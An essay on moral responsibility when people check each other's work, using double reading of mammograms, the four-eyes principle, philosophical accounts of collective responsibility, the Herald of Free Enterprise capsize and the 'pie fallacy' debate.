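# Shared responsibility in cooperative cognitive work: the four-eyes principle and moral responsibility in teams

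## The four-eyes principle and the meanings of responsibility

The four-eyes principle is the rule that a second person must check or approve a decision or piece of work before it takes effect. Banks, armed forces, hospitals and software companies use some version of it, often under another name, such as dual authorization, two-person control or maker-checker. Its purpose is practical, but it raises a moral question. If two people have looked at a piece of work and an error still gets through, which of them has to answer for it, and for how much of it?

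Definitions of the four-eyes principle differ in emphasis. Open Measure's *4-Eyes Principle*, a glossary entry on access to computer systems, stresses the order of events: one person prepares an important decision or operation, and another reviews and validates it before it takes effect. The Open Risk Manual's *Four Eyes Principle* adds that the second person must be independent and competent, and names two dangers, ordinary mistakes and fraud by insiders. The Association of Corporate Treasurers' ACT Wiki entry, *Four eyes*, presents the principle as a limit on any one employee, who should not be in a position both to commit a fraud or error and to conceal it in the usual course of work. These additions matter because an accomplice, or a colleague who signs everything, can give a second approval without checking the work.

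In a bank, one employee enters a payment and another releases it. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Article (2): Internal Control Framework* lists the four-eyes principle among the minimum controls for banks. In an American missile crew, two officers have to turn two launch keys at the same time, and the keys are too far apart for one person to reach both. In breast cancer screening, two radiologists read the same mammogram. In many software teams, a programmer's change goes into use only after a colleague has read and approved the code. The second person's job differs across these cases. A bank's approver and a code reviewer inspect something already finished, while the two officers perform one act together. Each radiologist does the whole task, and someone then has to combine their verdicts.

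### Judging together

In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, Kempt and Nagel (2022) begin their study of medical diagnosis by distinguishing cooperation from coordination. People cooperate when they pursue a common goal and divide the physical or mental tasks that lead to it. They coordinate when they have separate goals and adjust to one another, as drivers do in traffic. Surgical teams and physicians who diagnose a patient together both cooperate, but the physicians divide cognitive labour, the work of looking at evidence, weighing it and drawing a conclusion.

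Kempt and Nagel hold that people who cooperate in this way share responsibility for the result. An operation succeeds only if the surgeon, anaesthetist, radiologist and nurse each do their part correctly, and a mistake by any one physician puts a whole diagnosis at risk. The comparison is helpful but loose, because an anaesthetist cannot make up for a surgeon's slip, whereas a physician can sometimes make up for a colleague's mistake when both read the same image. Whether a good result needs every contribution, or only one good contribution out of two, depends on how the institution combines them.

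In medicine, this kind of cooperation is usually called a "second opinion", and Kempt and Nagel offer "four eyes principle" as a near-synonym. They classify second opinions by who initiates them.

- **The patient** may ask for one, to test a diagnosis or a treatment plan before accepting it. The other physician can confirm the diagnosis, disagree with it, or find that the evidence does not yet support any diagnosis.
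- **The physician** may ask a colleague, out of doubt or because the colleague knows more about the condition. Such requests are mostly informal and hard to tell from everyday consultation. Kempt and Nagel nevertheless attach duties to both sides. The physician who asks must hand over all the evidence, including whatever tells against the hoped-for answer, and the colleague must take as much care as if the diagnosis were theirs from the start.
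- **The institution** may require one. German breast screening brings in a second expert automatically, because physicians differ a good deal in what they see and both kinds of error are costly. A false alarm can lead to a needless biopsy, the removal of tissue for testing, and a missed tumour goes on growing. Conferences in which specialists from several disciplines settle on a diagnosis together also belong here.

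Only the second opinion required by an institution is a four-eyes principle in the strict sense, because a rule brings in the second person whether or not anyone has doubts. But the legal position is much the same for all kinds of second opinion. Kempt and Nagel note that, for most clinical purposes, liability stays with the physician in charge, who proposes the initial diagnosis and decides on the final one. They also hold that everyone involved shares responsibility. Both claims can be true because they concern different kinds of responsibility.

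### Five meanings of "responsible"

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a drunken sea captain to show that "responsibility" has several meanings. *Hart on Responsibility* opens its account of his classification with this story. The captain is responsible for the safety of his passengers. He insists that winter storms were responsible for the loss of the ship. His doctors consider him responsible for his actions, and a court holds him responsible for the deaths. Hart drew four senses from these uses: role, cause, capacity and liability. Later writers have divided the senses a little differently, and five matter most for people who judge in pairs.

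*Causal responsibility* means having helped to bring something about. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* gives the example of a faulty gasket that was responsible for a car's breakdown, though nobody would blame the gasket.

*Role responsibility* consists of the duties someone has because of a position or task. A captain is responsible for the ship's safety from the moment of taking command, before anything has gone wrong. This sense concerns what a person ought to do, while the others mostly concern what has already happened.

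*Answerability* means being open to the demand to give reasons for what one did or judged. Someone who knocks a stranger over in the street can expect to be asked why, and can reply with a justification (a car was coming) or an excuse (blind panic). Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, takes something close to this as the basic sense of responsibility, which he ties to the ability to explain oneself. The person must be able to offer reasons, even poor ones, and the question is fair even if the reply carries no penalty. If a gust of wind throws a pedestrian sideways, he can say what caused the movement but can't give a reason for it.

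*Blameworthiness*, or deserving blame, requires more than having a role. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) sets out conditions that apply whether or not machines are involved. The person must have been a cause of the outcome, able in practice to choose otherwise, and able to foresee what would follow. If these three conditions are met, it is reasonable to ask for the person's reasons. To deserve blame, the person must also have failed in a duty or in the care people expect from each other. A captain who drinks through the night and runs aground meets all four conditions. A sober captain who loses a ship in a storm that nobody could have forecast had the same role but is not to blame.

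*Liability* means being open to sanctions or to paying compensation, usually under law, and a person can be liable without being to blame. In another example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a customer slips in a shop and breaks a vase. Many people would say the customer owes the owner something, though the fall was an accident. Employers, likewise, often have to pay for wrongs their employees commit.

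Confusing these senses causes practical problems. Porter and colleagues report that NHS England advises investigators of patient-safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because readers associate it so strongly with blame and liability. Porter and colleagues think this worry is overstated. Being a cause is necessary for moral responsibility but far from sufficient, and an investigator who keeps that in mind can trace causes without accusing anyone.

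### Shared and collective responsibility

Shared responsibility is responsibility that several individuals each bear for one outcome, while collective responsibility belongs to a group as such, whether or not it also falls on its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) makes the same distinction and classes shared responsibility, like personal responsibility, as an individualistic notion. For example, "both surgeons are to blame" is a claim about two people, but "the hospital is to blame" may be a claim about an institution, and it could remain true after every member of staff had left.

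Philosophers disagree mostly about collective responsibility. Critics object that a group has no mind, so it cannot form the intentions that blame seems to require. In 1948, H. D. Lewis called the notion barbarous because he took it to mean blaming people for what others did. Defenders such as Peter French reply that some things are true only of groups. For example, a team can lose a match or disband, which no single player can do. Shared responsibility avoids most of this dispute because it requires no agent beyond the individuals.

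French also distinguished loose aggregates from organised groups. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* uses this distinction to classify cases. A crowd around a road accident is an aggregate, and any responsibility it has falls on the people in it. A university has procedures for making decisions and admitting members, and it outlasts its members, so French would accept that it can be responsible in its own right.

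Joel Feinberg, another philosopher of law, described four ways a group may bear responsibility. First, a whole group may be held liable for the fault of a few, as when a ship's entire crew loses shore leave because several sailors misbehaved. Second, all the members may be at fault in the same way although only some of them cause harm, as when many people drive home drunk and one of them hits somebody. Third, every member's fault may contribute to the harm. Fourth, the fault may belong to the group itself in a way that cannot be divided among its members. Two colleagues who each carelessly overlook the same error come closest to the third case. If the problem is how their employer organised the checking, the fault may be the organisation's.

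### Two radiologists and one missed cancer

Suppose two radiologists read every mammogram in a screening programme. Each reads the image without knowing the other's verdict and either flags it, which is a vote to call the woman back for tests, or passes it as normal. One woman's image shows a small tumour, but both radiologists pass it and the programme tells her that her result is normal. A year later, a doctor finds the cancer, which has grown.

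Cases like this happen regularly. According to *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, reviewers who looked back at earlier images could see signs of 20–25 per cent of interval cancers, which come to light between two rounds of screening. But these reviewers knew that a tumour was there, which makes a shadow easier to find. A miss is also weak evidence of carelessness because even experienced readers routinely miss cancers. Duijm, Louwman and colleagues (2009), in *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, followed 106,093 Dutch screening examinations for two years and estimated that a single radiologist would have caught 63.9 per cent of the cancers. The figures for the eight individual readers, all with years of experience, ranged from 51.5 to 75.0 per cent. This is why programmes pay for a second reader. *Impact of the second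 reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports that in 99,013 screens, the first reader alone found 616 cancers and double reading found 698, while false alarms rose from 2,312 to 2,842.

A programme with two verdicts needs a rule for combining them. Under the *either-reader rule*, one radiologist's flag is enough to recall the woman, so a cancer gets through only if both miss it. Under the *both-readers rule*, both must flag the image before she is recalled, so a cancer gets through if either misses it. Both rules apply the four-eyes principle, but the either-reader rule requires two people's consent for the all-clear, while the both-readers rule requires it for the recall. A bank that needs two approvals for a payment follows the same kind of rule as the either-reader programme, since one refusal stops the payment just as one flag prevents the all-clear.

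Actual programmes often do something in between. Duijm and colleagues describe some that recall a woman if one reader flags her, without discussion, others that recall her only if the readers agree, and others that send disagreements to a panel. Guidance from the European Commission describes settling conflicting readings through a third reader or a discussion between the two. Two readers with an arbiter are the European standard, as *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* notes, while one reader is the norm in the United States. The readers also don't always work independently. In the Dutch programme, the second radiologist could see the first one's opinion and only aimed not to look before deciding. The two pure rules are still useful because they show how much can depend on something that neither radiologist controls.

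Both radiologists in the example overlooked the tumour. Under the either-reader rule, each could have brought the woman back by flagging the image. Under the both-readers rule, a flag from one of them would have changed nothing, since the other had passed the image. Yet they looked at the same image with the same care in both cases.

*Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on civilian harm and military teams of people and machines, cites a declaration that expresses the senses of responsibility as questions: what made this happen, whose duty was it, who must answer for it, and who is liable? In this case, the answers differ. Each radiologist had a duty to read the image properly, and each can fairly be asked what they saw and why they passed it. Whether either deserves blame depends on facts that the outcome does not settle, such as whether the tumour was so faint that most careful readers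 would have missed it, or whether one of them hurried and trusted the other to catch anything serious. The hospital might owe compensation even if both were careful. The pair is also hardly an organised group. The eight radiologists whom Duijm and colleagues followed worked in 28 different pairings, so a claim of collective responsibility would fit the programme, which chose the readers and the rule, much better than it would fit any two of them.

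That leaves several questions open. What makes each radiologist responsible for the joint result, and not only for their own reading? Does having a colleague reduce either one's share of responsibility? How many errors does a second check catch, and do people check less carefully when they know someone else is checking too? If the two had disagreed, what would each have owed the other, and does agreement entitle them to stop asking questions? Whom do people blame in such cases, and whom does the law require to check and to answer for the result?

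These questions all change if one of the readers is a machine. It can flag an image or pass it, and its output can determine whether the woman is called back. But Porter and colleagues hold that such a system can have tasks without having duties. They argue that it has no moral duties because it cannot choose to act otherwise, and no legal duties because no legal system counts it as a person. Kempt and Nagel leave open whether a machine has goals, which it would need in order to cooperate. They propose that it may confirm a physician's diagnosis, but that a second physician is needed if the two disagree. Does the remaining radiologist then answer for both readings, or does nobody answer for part of the result?

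## What makes each member of a team responsible for the joint result

Both radiologists passed the image, and the programme sent the woman a single result. Each radiologist is responsible for their own reading. It is less obvious why either should also be responsible for the result, which depended on a colleague's reading and on a rule that neither chose. Philosophers who think they are both responsible for it disagree about why. Some base this responsibility on what each person contributed, and others on the fact that the two were acting together. Still others base it on membership of a group, or on the view that the group itself acted.

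Two versions of the case help to compare these accounts. In the *double miss*, both radiologists overlook the tumour. In the *careless second reader*, the first radiologist flags the tumour, but the second, who wants to go home, barely looks at the image before passing it. The programme still recalls the woman under the either-reader rule, so the carelessness harms nobody. Yet most people would say that the second radiologist did something wrong.

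### Whether the result needed each contribution

Kempt and Nagel argue that team members share responsibility, first in surgery and then in diagnosis, because the joint result requires a correct contribution from each of them. Double reading is a difficult case for this argument, because programmes add a second reader so that a good result will not always depend on the first. The rule for combining the readings and the content of the image determine whether success requires one correct reading or two.

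| | The woman has a tumour | The woman is healthy |
|---|---|---|
| **Either-reader rule** | One correct reading is enough | Success takes two correct readings |
| **Both-readers rule** | Success takes two correct readings | One correct reading is enough |

Under the either-reader rule, the argument works for healthy women, because one false alarm is enough to recall them. It often fails for women with cancer, whom the programme exists to help. In the study of 99,013 screens, the first reader found 616 of the 698 cancers, so a correct second reading was necessary for only the other 82, or about 12 per cent. If responsibility depended on necessity, a second reader who flagged all 698 would share responsibility for finding only those 82, even though the reader did the same work on every image and could not tell which cancers the first reader had missed.

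The argument has a similar problem with the double miss. Each miss was pivotal under the either-reader rule, meaning that the outcome would have been different without it. Neither was pivotal under the both-readers rule, so if only pivotal misses counted, nobody would be responsible under that rule for overlooking the tumour.

Voting produces the same puzzle on a larger scale. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, points out that when a motion passes by a comfortable margin, no single voter is pivotal, even if every supporter knew what they were voting for and wanted it. He concludes that being pivotal is too strict a test and suggests a weaker one from the theory of causation, under which an action counts as a contribution if it was a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome.

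This test gives the right answer for the double miss. Under the both-readers rule, either reader's miss combined with the rule is enough to produce the all-clear, and the rule alone is not, so both misses count. Under the either-reader rule, both misses count because the smallest sufficient set contains them. But the test also counts the clerk who posted the letter, because without the letter the woman would not have received an all-clear. It identifies who contributed to a result, and something else has to determine which of them must answer for it. It also helps little in the case of the careless second reader, where there is no missed cancer for anyone to have contributed to.

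A duty of diligence can partly explain why each member is responsible for the joint result. Kempt and Nagel require a second physician to take as much care as the first, and their claim about diagnosis is weaker than their claim about surgery. They write that an incorrect contribution *endangers* the diagnosis, which can be true even when a colleague's correct reading saves it. A second reader who barely looks at an image has removed a safeguard without knowing whether the patient needs it. Kempt and Nagel also observe that a second opinion makes the physician in charge more confident of the final diagnosis. A careless agreement can have the same effect without justifying that confidence.

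The repair succeeds, but it replaces the original argument. The second reader is now responsible because of a duty that came with the task, whether or not the result needed the reading. The duty also explains only part of a reader's responsibility. A radiologist who looked carefully and still missed a faint tumour has fulfilled it, but if the woman asks how two people missed her cancer, that radiologist can't reasonably reply that the joint result is somebody else's business.

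### Taking part in something together

In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher of law Christopher Kutz argues that members of a group can be accountable for harm the group does, whatever difference each of them made to it. They can be accountable because each has a *participatory intention*, which is an intention to do their own part in something they do as a group. One of his examples is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that a single crew added almost nothing to the destruction, but every crew flew to do its share.

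This idea removes the problem with the both-readers rule in screening. Each radiologist read the image as one half of a double reading, so the result is partly theirs even though neither could have changed it alone. The comparison with the bomber crews is imperfect, because the crews intended the destruction, while the radiologists were trying to prevent the harm that followed. Some philosophers think this difference is decisive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Steven Sverdlik's view that it is unfair to blame people for a result they did not intend, whether they acted alone or with others. Taken strictly, that view would also excuse careless drivers, who do not intend the crashes they cause. A better view is that the intention to take part connects a radiologist to the joint result and makes it fair to ask for an explanation, but blame also requires a fault, such as hurrying.

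Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action, sets stricter conditions than Kutz does for a shared intention. On the definition quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, two people share an intention to paint a house together only if each intends that *they* paint it, and intends this to happen because of both their intentions and through plans that fit together. This must also be common knowledge between them. Their plans do not fit if one plans to paint the whole house red and the other blue.

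In an earlier paper, *Shared Cooperative Activity* (1992), Bratman described a fuller kind of cooperation, in which the partners also respond to each other as they act and are committed to supporting each other. He imagined two singers who both intend to perform a duet but would not help each other if one lost their place. They sing together intentionally, but he would not call it shared cooperative activity.

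Two radiologists who read without seeing each other's verdicts look rather like those singers. The programme forbids them to respond to each other while they read, and they may hardly know each other. But each knows that a colleague will read the same image, and the programme has made their plans fit together. Each reader best supports the other by looking at the image as though nobody else were going to, since one may notice a faint tumour that the other overlooks. The second reader who goes home early withdraws that support. Bratman's theory, though not offered as an account of blame, explains why the first reader, as well as the patient, would have grounds for complaint.

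Seumas Miller's account of joint action comes closest to describing what radiologists do. People act jointly, in his account, when each does something towards an end they all have. A *joint epistemic action* is one whose end is knowledge or a sound judgement, as when detectives investigate different parts of one crime. Miller treats voting as a mechanism that turns separate acts into a joint result, and a rule for combining two readings works the same way. Each member is individually responsible for their own contribution and jointly responsible with the others for the end they pursued.

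Miller's account doesn't require a group mind, and it applies to people who never meet. Its weak point is the assumption that they all have the same end. A radiologist may be reading scans only to finish a list or earn a fee. The natural reply is that a radiologist who accepts the task takes on its purpose, whatever the private motive, and can't escape responsibility by not caring about the result. This is sensible, but it brings back role responsibility, because the indifferent radiologist is now bound by the job rather than by a state of mind.

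### Membership and shared attitudes

Membership is a weaker ground for responsibility. Feinberg linked one form of group liability to solidarity, which he understood as members taking a strong interest in one another's interests. A close-knit ship's crew may accept a common penalty for this reason. But Feinberg thought that guilt, unlike liability, cannot pass from one person to another. Two radiologists may belong to the same department, pay into the same insurance scheme and feel embarrassed by each other's mistakes, but this does not make a careful one guilty of the other's carelessness.

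Feinberg's classification is more helpful for the careless second reader. This radiologist, like his drunk drivers who get home without hitting anyone, is as much at fault as someone whose carelessness does harm, and was just lucky that the first reader was paying attention.

The philosopher Larry May extends responsibility further, to the relationships and attitudes that make harm possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he sets two conditions for calling an action collective. The members' relationship must enable each of them to act in ways they could not alone, and some of them must have authority to present their actions as the group's. A screening programme meets both conditions, because no radiologist can produce a double-read result alone and the programme has the authority to issue one.

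May also holds that people can share responsibility for harm because they share the attitudes that lead to it. He and others apply this to racism, where people who never personally attack anyone may still help sustain a climate in which attacks happen. A screening unit could have a similar but much milder problem. If everyone there regards the second reading as a formality and jokes about colleagues who take their time over it, even those who read carefully may have helped make the next careless reading more likely.

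Peter French objects that groups held together only by an attitude lack the organisation that moral agency requires. May's idea also does not easily explain an individual's fault. A new radiologist who skims images in a unit where everyone else takes the work seriously does not share the unit's attitude, but is no less at fault for that.

### The organisation as the one who acted

Some philosophers hold that the group itself can be responsible, and that nobody can always translate its responsibility into that of its members. Christian List and Philip Pettit defend this view in *Group Agency* (2011). In his later chapter, List first defines an agent in general. An agent has states that represent how things are and others that set its goals, and it acts on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals. This is a low bar, which even a thermostat can clear. An agent that is fit to be held responsible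 must also meet three further conditions:

1. It can make judgements about right and wrong and let them guide what it does.
2. It has the information it needs to assess its choices, or reasonable access to it.
3. It has the freedom and control needed to make those choices.

List argues that a well-organised company or court can satisfy all three. Its board can consider a risky action and reject it on moral grounds, its staff can collect information about the consequences, and its decision procedure can control what happens next. He also argues that such groups really are agents, because economists and students of international relations can't explain what firms and states do without ascribing beliefs and goals to them. In other sciences, people normally treat the fact that they can't explain something without an entity as a reason to think the entity is real.

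He argues that a group's judgment can differ from its members' judgments, using the example of three judges who must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is liable only if the contract was valid, it prohibited a certain act and he did it.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Did he do it?** | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Did the contract prohibit it?** | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
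| **Was the contract valid?** | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Is he liable?** | No | No | No | No |

All three judges think the defendant is not liable. But if the court votes on each of the three preliminary questions and derives its verdict from the majority answers, it will find him liable. The procedure is reasonable, yet no judge supports the verdict. If only those who supported a decision could be responsible for it, none of the judges would be responsible for this one. List therefore places the responsibility with the court.

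The example shows that a group's verdict can differ from the opinion of every member, but the members may still be responsible for it. Each judge voted knowing how the court would combine the votes, and on Kutz's or Miller's account that is enough to connect each of them to the verdict. List concedes in a note that the case is more complicated for anyone who thinks a person can be responsible for an outcome without supporting it.

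Individualists object to holding groups themselves morally responsible. R. S. Downie argued that collectives make no moral choices and therefore have no moral faults, and Jan Narveson argued that only individuals can literally bear full responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia challenges List and Pettit specifically on group control. They reply that control is no more mysterious in a group than in a person, but this does not explain how a group could exercise any control beyond what its members exercise.

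In *From Moral Agency to Collective Wrongs*, Marion Smiley agrees with the critics that groups cannot intend or act in the sense that blame usually requires, because they have no consciousness. But she attributes this requirement to one idea of responsibility, derived from Kant, which bases blame on an agent's own free will. She thinks that idea is hard to defend even for individuals, because blame always depends partly on people's practices of blaming. She proposes asking instead whether a group can produce bad things and be an appropriate target of blame for them. This makes it much easier to justify blaming corporations, but critics could fairly object that it does so by changing the meaning of "blame".

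The dispute matters less for the radiologists, because two people whose readings a rule combines are not a group agent even by List's standards. The pair has no beliefs or goals of its own, and it stops existing when the shift ends. The programme is a better candidate because it can compare its readers' results, discover that too many tumours get through and change the rule. List also says that individuals may be responsible for what an organisation does by carrying out its actions, authorising them or designing its structure. The radiologists carry out the screening. If the programme uses the both-readers rule and a tumour gets through because one reader missed it, the people who chose and approved that rule are also partly responsible.

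### Many hands and the Herald of Free Enterprise

The more people play such roles, the harder it becomes to say who is responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the *problem of many hands* in 1980, writing about government decisions to which many officials contribute in different ways. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that person often had little to do with the decision. He also rejected blaming everybody, or only the institution, because that ignores the differences between those who pushed a policy through and those who argued against it. He preferred to examine what each official contributed, and whether ignorance or compulsion excused it.

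A *responsibility void* is more serious than the problem of many hands, in which investigators may be unable to find the responsible people. In a void, nobody is responsible, or at least nobody's fault matches the harm, because each person acted reasonably in the circumstances or did only some small thing wrong.

Philosophers often illustrate shared responsibility with the Herald of Free Enterprise, a British car ferry that capsized just outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge on 6 March 1987. The ship had sailed with its bow doors open, and the sea flooded the car deck. The accident killed 193 people, according to the British government's accident page, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*.

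Mr Justice Sheen, who led the official investigation, described a chain of failed checks. The assistant bosun, whose job was to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin. The chief officer had to make sure they were shut, but he left the car deck before anybody had shut them. The captain could not see the doors from the bridge and had no warning light for them. He received no report of a problem before he sailed, and under the company's standing orders he was to assume in that case that the ship was ready.

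This arrangement resembles a four-eyes rule but lacks its essential part, the second person's check. The captain's decision to sail looked like a final approval, but it involved no check of the doors, because the company had taught its captains to treat silence as a report that all was well. The captain could not tell from silence whether the man responsible for the doors had closed them or was asleep.

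At the inquiry, the company's lawyer blamed human error "both afloat and ashore". The Los Angeles Times' *Ferry Owners Take Blame for Disaster, Admit Errors* reports that he told the court the company "takes full responsibility for this casualty". Prosecutors charged seven individuals and the company with manslaughter, but the trial collapsed in 1990. The main question was whether the danger had been obvious to the defendants. Communication within the company was so poor that prosecutors could not prove the defendants knew of earlier sailings with open doors, so the company's bad organisation helped the people who ran it to defend themselves. The court could not convict the company for its bad organisation either, because the law first required an individual who was personally guilty.

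Pettit used the case to argue for holding companies responsible in their own right, and List uses it for the same purpose. But List warns that even if individual responsibility sometimes falls short, and even if this is undesirable, it does not follow that a group must be responsible for the rest. He imagines an unforeseeable crush in a town centre in which people get hurt although no pedestrian, police officer or official did anything wrong. No one is to blame in such a case, and calling the crowd an agent would not change that. Collectivists therefore have to show that the ferry company met the conditions for responsibility, not just that no one else is to blame.

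The Herald disaster is also a doubtful example of a responsibility void. Sheen found serious faults in the assistant bosun, the chief officer and the captain, and he suspended both officers' certificates. He also criticised managers on shore, who had dismissed captains' request for indicator lights on the bridge. The criminal trial showed only that nobody could be convicted of manslaughter under the law of the time, not that nobody deserved blame.

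Individualists can generalise this reply through *tracing*. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but people still hold the driver responsible, because the drinking was under the driver's control and its dangers were easy to foresee. The managers of a badly run company may be unable to foresee a particular accident because nobody tells them anything. If they could have built a working reporting system earlier but didn't, their fault traces back to that failure. A radiologist who misses a tumour at the end of a double shift may have been too tired to do better, and the fault may lie with the radiologist for volunteering, or with the manager who drew up the rota.

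Tracing works only if the earlier decision was free and its dangers were foreseeable at the time. The philosopher Manuel Vargas has argued that tracing often fails because people form habits and make choices long before they could guess the consequences. A company's procedures can grow in the same way, through dozens of small, sensible changes that no one reviewed as a whole. Virginia Held's work on unorganised groups suggests an answer for some of these cases. She argued that strangers who watch an assault, and who could have stopped it together though not alone, can be responsible for failing to organise themselves. Colleagues who all know that a check has become a formality are better placed to organise than strangers, since they can raise the matter at the next meeting.

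The individual responsibility that remains after tracing may still seem too little for 193 deaths. List expects this because he sees no reason why individual shares should always add up to the group's responsibility. But this treats responsibility as an amount, which critics of the "pie fallacy" reject. A more cautious conclusion is that the company had duties that no individual had alone, such as maintaining a system in which somebody checked the doors. It could fail in those duties whether or not its managers were individually at fault.

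### The careless second reader

The case of the careless second reader raises none of these difficulties, since the fault is plain and could only be the second reader's. Several of the accounts still have trouble explaining it. The first reader had found the tumour, so the result did not depend on a correct second reading. The programme as a whole did what its designers intended. Shared attitudes may explain the second reader's habits, but the second reader would be at fault even without those attitudes.

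The duty of diligence gives the best explanation. It begins when the radiologist accepts the image and applies regardless of what the colleague has seen, so a correct first reading can't cancel it. On its own, this may seem only to restate that carelessness is wrong, but the participation accounts explain why it is wrong. The woman and the first reader are both relying on two readings. By entering a verdict, the second reader tells them that there have been two, which is untrue if the second reader didn't read the image carefully, even if the verdict is correct.

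The second reader is to blame only for the careless reading, however, because the cancer was still found. Under the both-readers rule, the same few seconds of inattention would have meant that the woman went home with a growing tumour, and the second reader would have been responsible for that too, despite being no more careless.

This kind of fault is hard to detect from the results of individual cases. Fewer than one in a hundred of the 99,013 screens led to a diagnosis of cancer, so a second reader who passed every image without opening it would have been right about 99 times in 100, and the fault would probably have gone unnoticed until a missed cancer came to light.

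## Whether sharing responsibility makes each person's share smaller

One intuitive view is that the people responsible for an outcome divide a fixed amount of responsibility for it. On this view, if both radiologists are responsible for the missed cancer, each might bear half the responsibility, whereas a radiologist who had missed it alone would bear all of it. A colleague who makes the same mistake therefore reduces the first radiologist's responsibility. Everyday language supports this view, since people talk of apportioning responsibility or shifting it onto somebody else. Some therapists also ask patients who blame themselves too harshly to draw a pie chart and give a slice to everyone who played a part.

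The philosopher Michael Zimmerman in 1985 rejected the view that people divide a fixed amount of responsibility, which critics now call the *pie fallacy*. He agreed that several people can be responsible for one outcome, but denied that this makes any of them less responsible. In one of his cases, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several people push a boulder off a cliff onto a vehicle. Adding another person makes each push matter less, but it seems absurd that it should also make each person less responsible. Zimmerman holds every participant fully responsible, except people such as a teenager whom the others forced to join in.

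Feinberg and May disagree with Zimmerman. They think responsibility should follow each person's contribution, so the leaders of a looting mob bear more of it than those who hung back. The shares don't have to add up to a fixed total, so the size of the group matters only if it changes how much each member contributed.

In *Shared responsibility and ethical dilutionism* (1985), Gregory Mellema examined the idea that acting with others dilutes responsibility. In *Individuals, Groups, and Shared Moral Responsibility* (1988), he tried to separate what really affects a person's share from what people wrongly believe affects it. He considered factors such as acting with others, the order in which people act, and taking risks as a group. The distinction is useful for people who check each other's work. A colleague who withholds evidence or gives false reassurance changes what the other person could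 have known, which merely sharing the fault does not do.

Dilution also has the uncomfortable consequence that a large group can kill someone without any member being guilty of much. Indiana University's *Who Is Responsible* illustrates this with Shirley Jackson's story about a village that stones one of its members to death every year. If about 300 villagers divide the blame equally, each has 1/300 of the blame for a death. A would-be murderer could exploit this by recruiting a million people to drop one grain of sand each into a pit where the victim lies. A hospital that hires a second radiologist has better motives, but blame would be divided in the same way. If both radiologists missed a woman's cancer, each would have less to answer for, although the harm to her would be as great as if only one had read the scan.

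### Parfit's rescue missions

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit finds a similar mistake in how people think about doing good. He calls it the *Share-of-the-Total View*, which holds that people who produce a benefit together each produce an equal share of it. He tests the view by imagining a hundred miners trapped in a flooded mine. Four people standing on a platform can raise the lift and save them all. Five people are available, and one of them could instead go elsewhere and save ten other people single-handed.

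If all five go to the mine, each one's share is twenty lives. Twenty is more than ten, so on this view the fifth person should go to the mine too. But the other four would have saved the miners anyway, and the ten people the fifth could have saved would die needlessly.

A defender could subtract from a newcomer's share whatever the newcomer takes away from the others' shares. Four rescuers would have had shares of twenty-five lives each, so the fifth person reduces each of their shares by five, or twenty in all, and has a net share of zero. That gives the right answer here, but Parfit has a second case in which it fails. Only four people can help, the lift needs all four, and one of them could save fifty people elsewhere. A quarter of a hundred lives is only twenty-five, so on the revised view this person should save the fifty, and the hundred die. To avoid this, the defender must also credit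 each rescuer with the seventy-five lives that the others could not have saved without them. Each of the four then counts as saving all hundred. The "shares" now add up to four hundred lives, so calling them shares no longer makes sense. Parfit recommends simply comparing how many people would be saved under each option.

Hospital managers could make the same mistake. An equal split of the 698 cancers in the study of 99,013 screens would credit the second reader with finding 349, but hiring that reader led to only 82 more being found. A manager deciding where a radiologist would do the most good needs the number of additional cancers found.

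But looking only at the difference each act made also has a defect. Parfit imagines that X and Y shoot him at the same moment, and that either shot alone would have killed him. Given what the other did, neither made any difference, so neither harmed him in Parfit's sense. To avoid the absurd conclusion that neither acted wrongly, he adds that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. To exclude bystanders, he counts only the acts of the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

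The double miss under the both-readers rule has the same structure, since the radiologists could have secured a recall only together. Parfit's principle explains how each could still have acted wrongly. It does not settle how responsible each is, because Parfit was asking what people ought to do, not how to judge them afterwards.

### Kaiserman's three assassins

Alex Kaiserman, the philosopher who named the pie fallacy, agrees with Zimmerman that a person's responsibility for an outcome depends only on facts about that person, the outcome and the connection between them. Other people can change those facts, for instance by drugging someone who then becomes violent, but their own responsibility does not in itself reduce anyone else's.

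Kaiserman thinks the connection has three dimensions, and someone can be more or less responsible along each. The *causal* dimension is how much the person's act contributed to the outcome. The *agential* dimension is how far the act was free, which he understands as responding to reasons for and against it. A kleptomaniac who steals a watch causes the owner's loss but has no control over the theft. The *epistemic* dimension is how far the person foresaw the outcome or should have foreseen it. Someone who takes a dog to the park on a bright day is not responsible if lightning strikes the dog.

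For a radiologist, exhaustion affects the agential dimension and the faintness of a tumour affects the epistemic one. If neither reader sees the other's verdict, a colleague's miss changes neither of these. It can only affect a reader's share through the causal dimension, which Kaiserman examines with three cases:

1. **One Assassin.** A shoots the victim, who dies.
2. **Two Assassins.** A and B shoot the victim at the same time. Either bullet would have been enough.
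3. **Hardy Victim.** A and B shoot the victim at the same time, but this victim is so tough that it takes both bullets.

A has the same intention, control and knowledge in all three cases. In One Assassin, A's shot is enough to kill the victim, and A is fully responsible for the death. In Two Assassins, A's shot is still enough, and B adds a second sufficient cause without weakening the first, so A and B are both fully responsible. Kaiserman needs only this case of overdetermination to argue against a fixed amount of responsibility, because if there were only one death's worth to divide, A's share would have to fall when B joined in.

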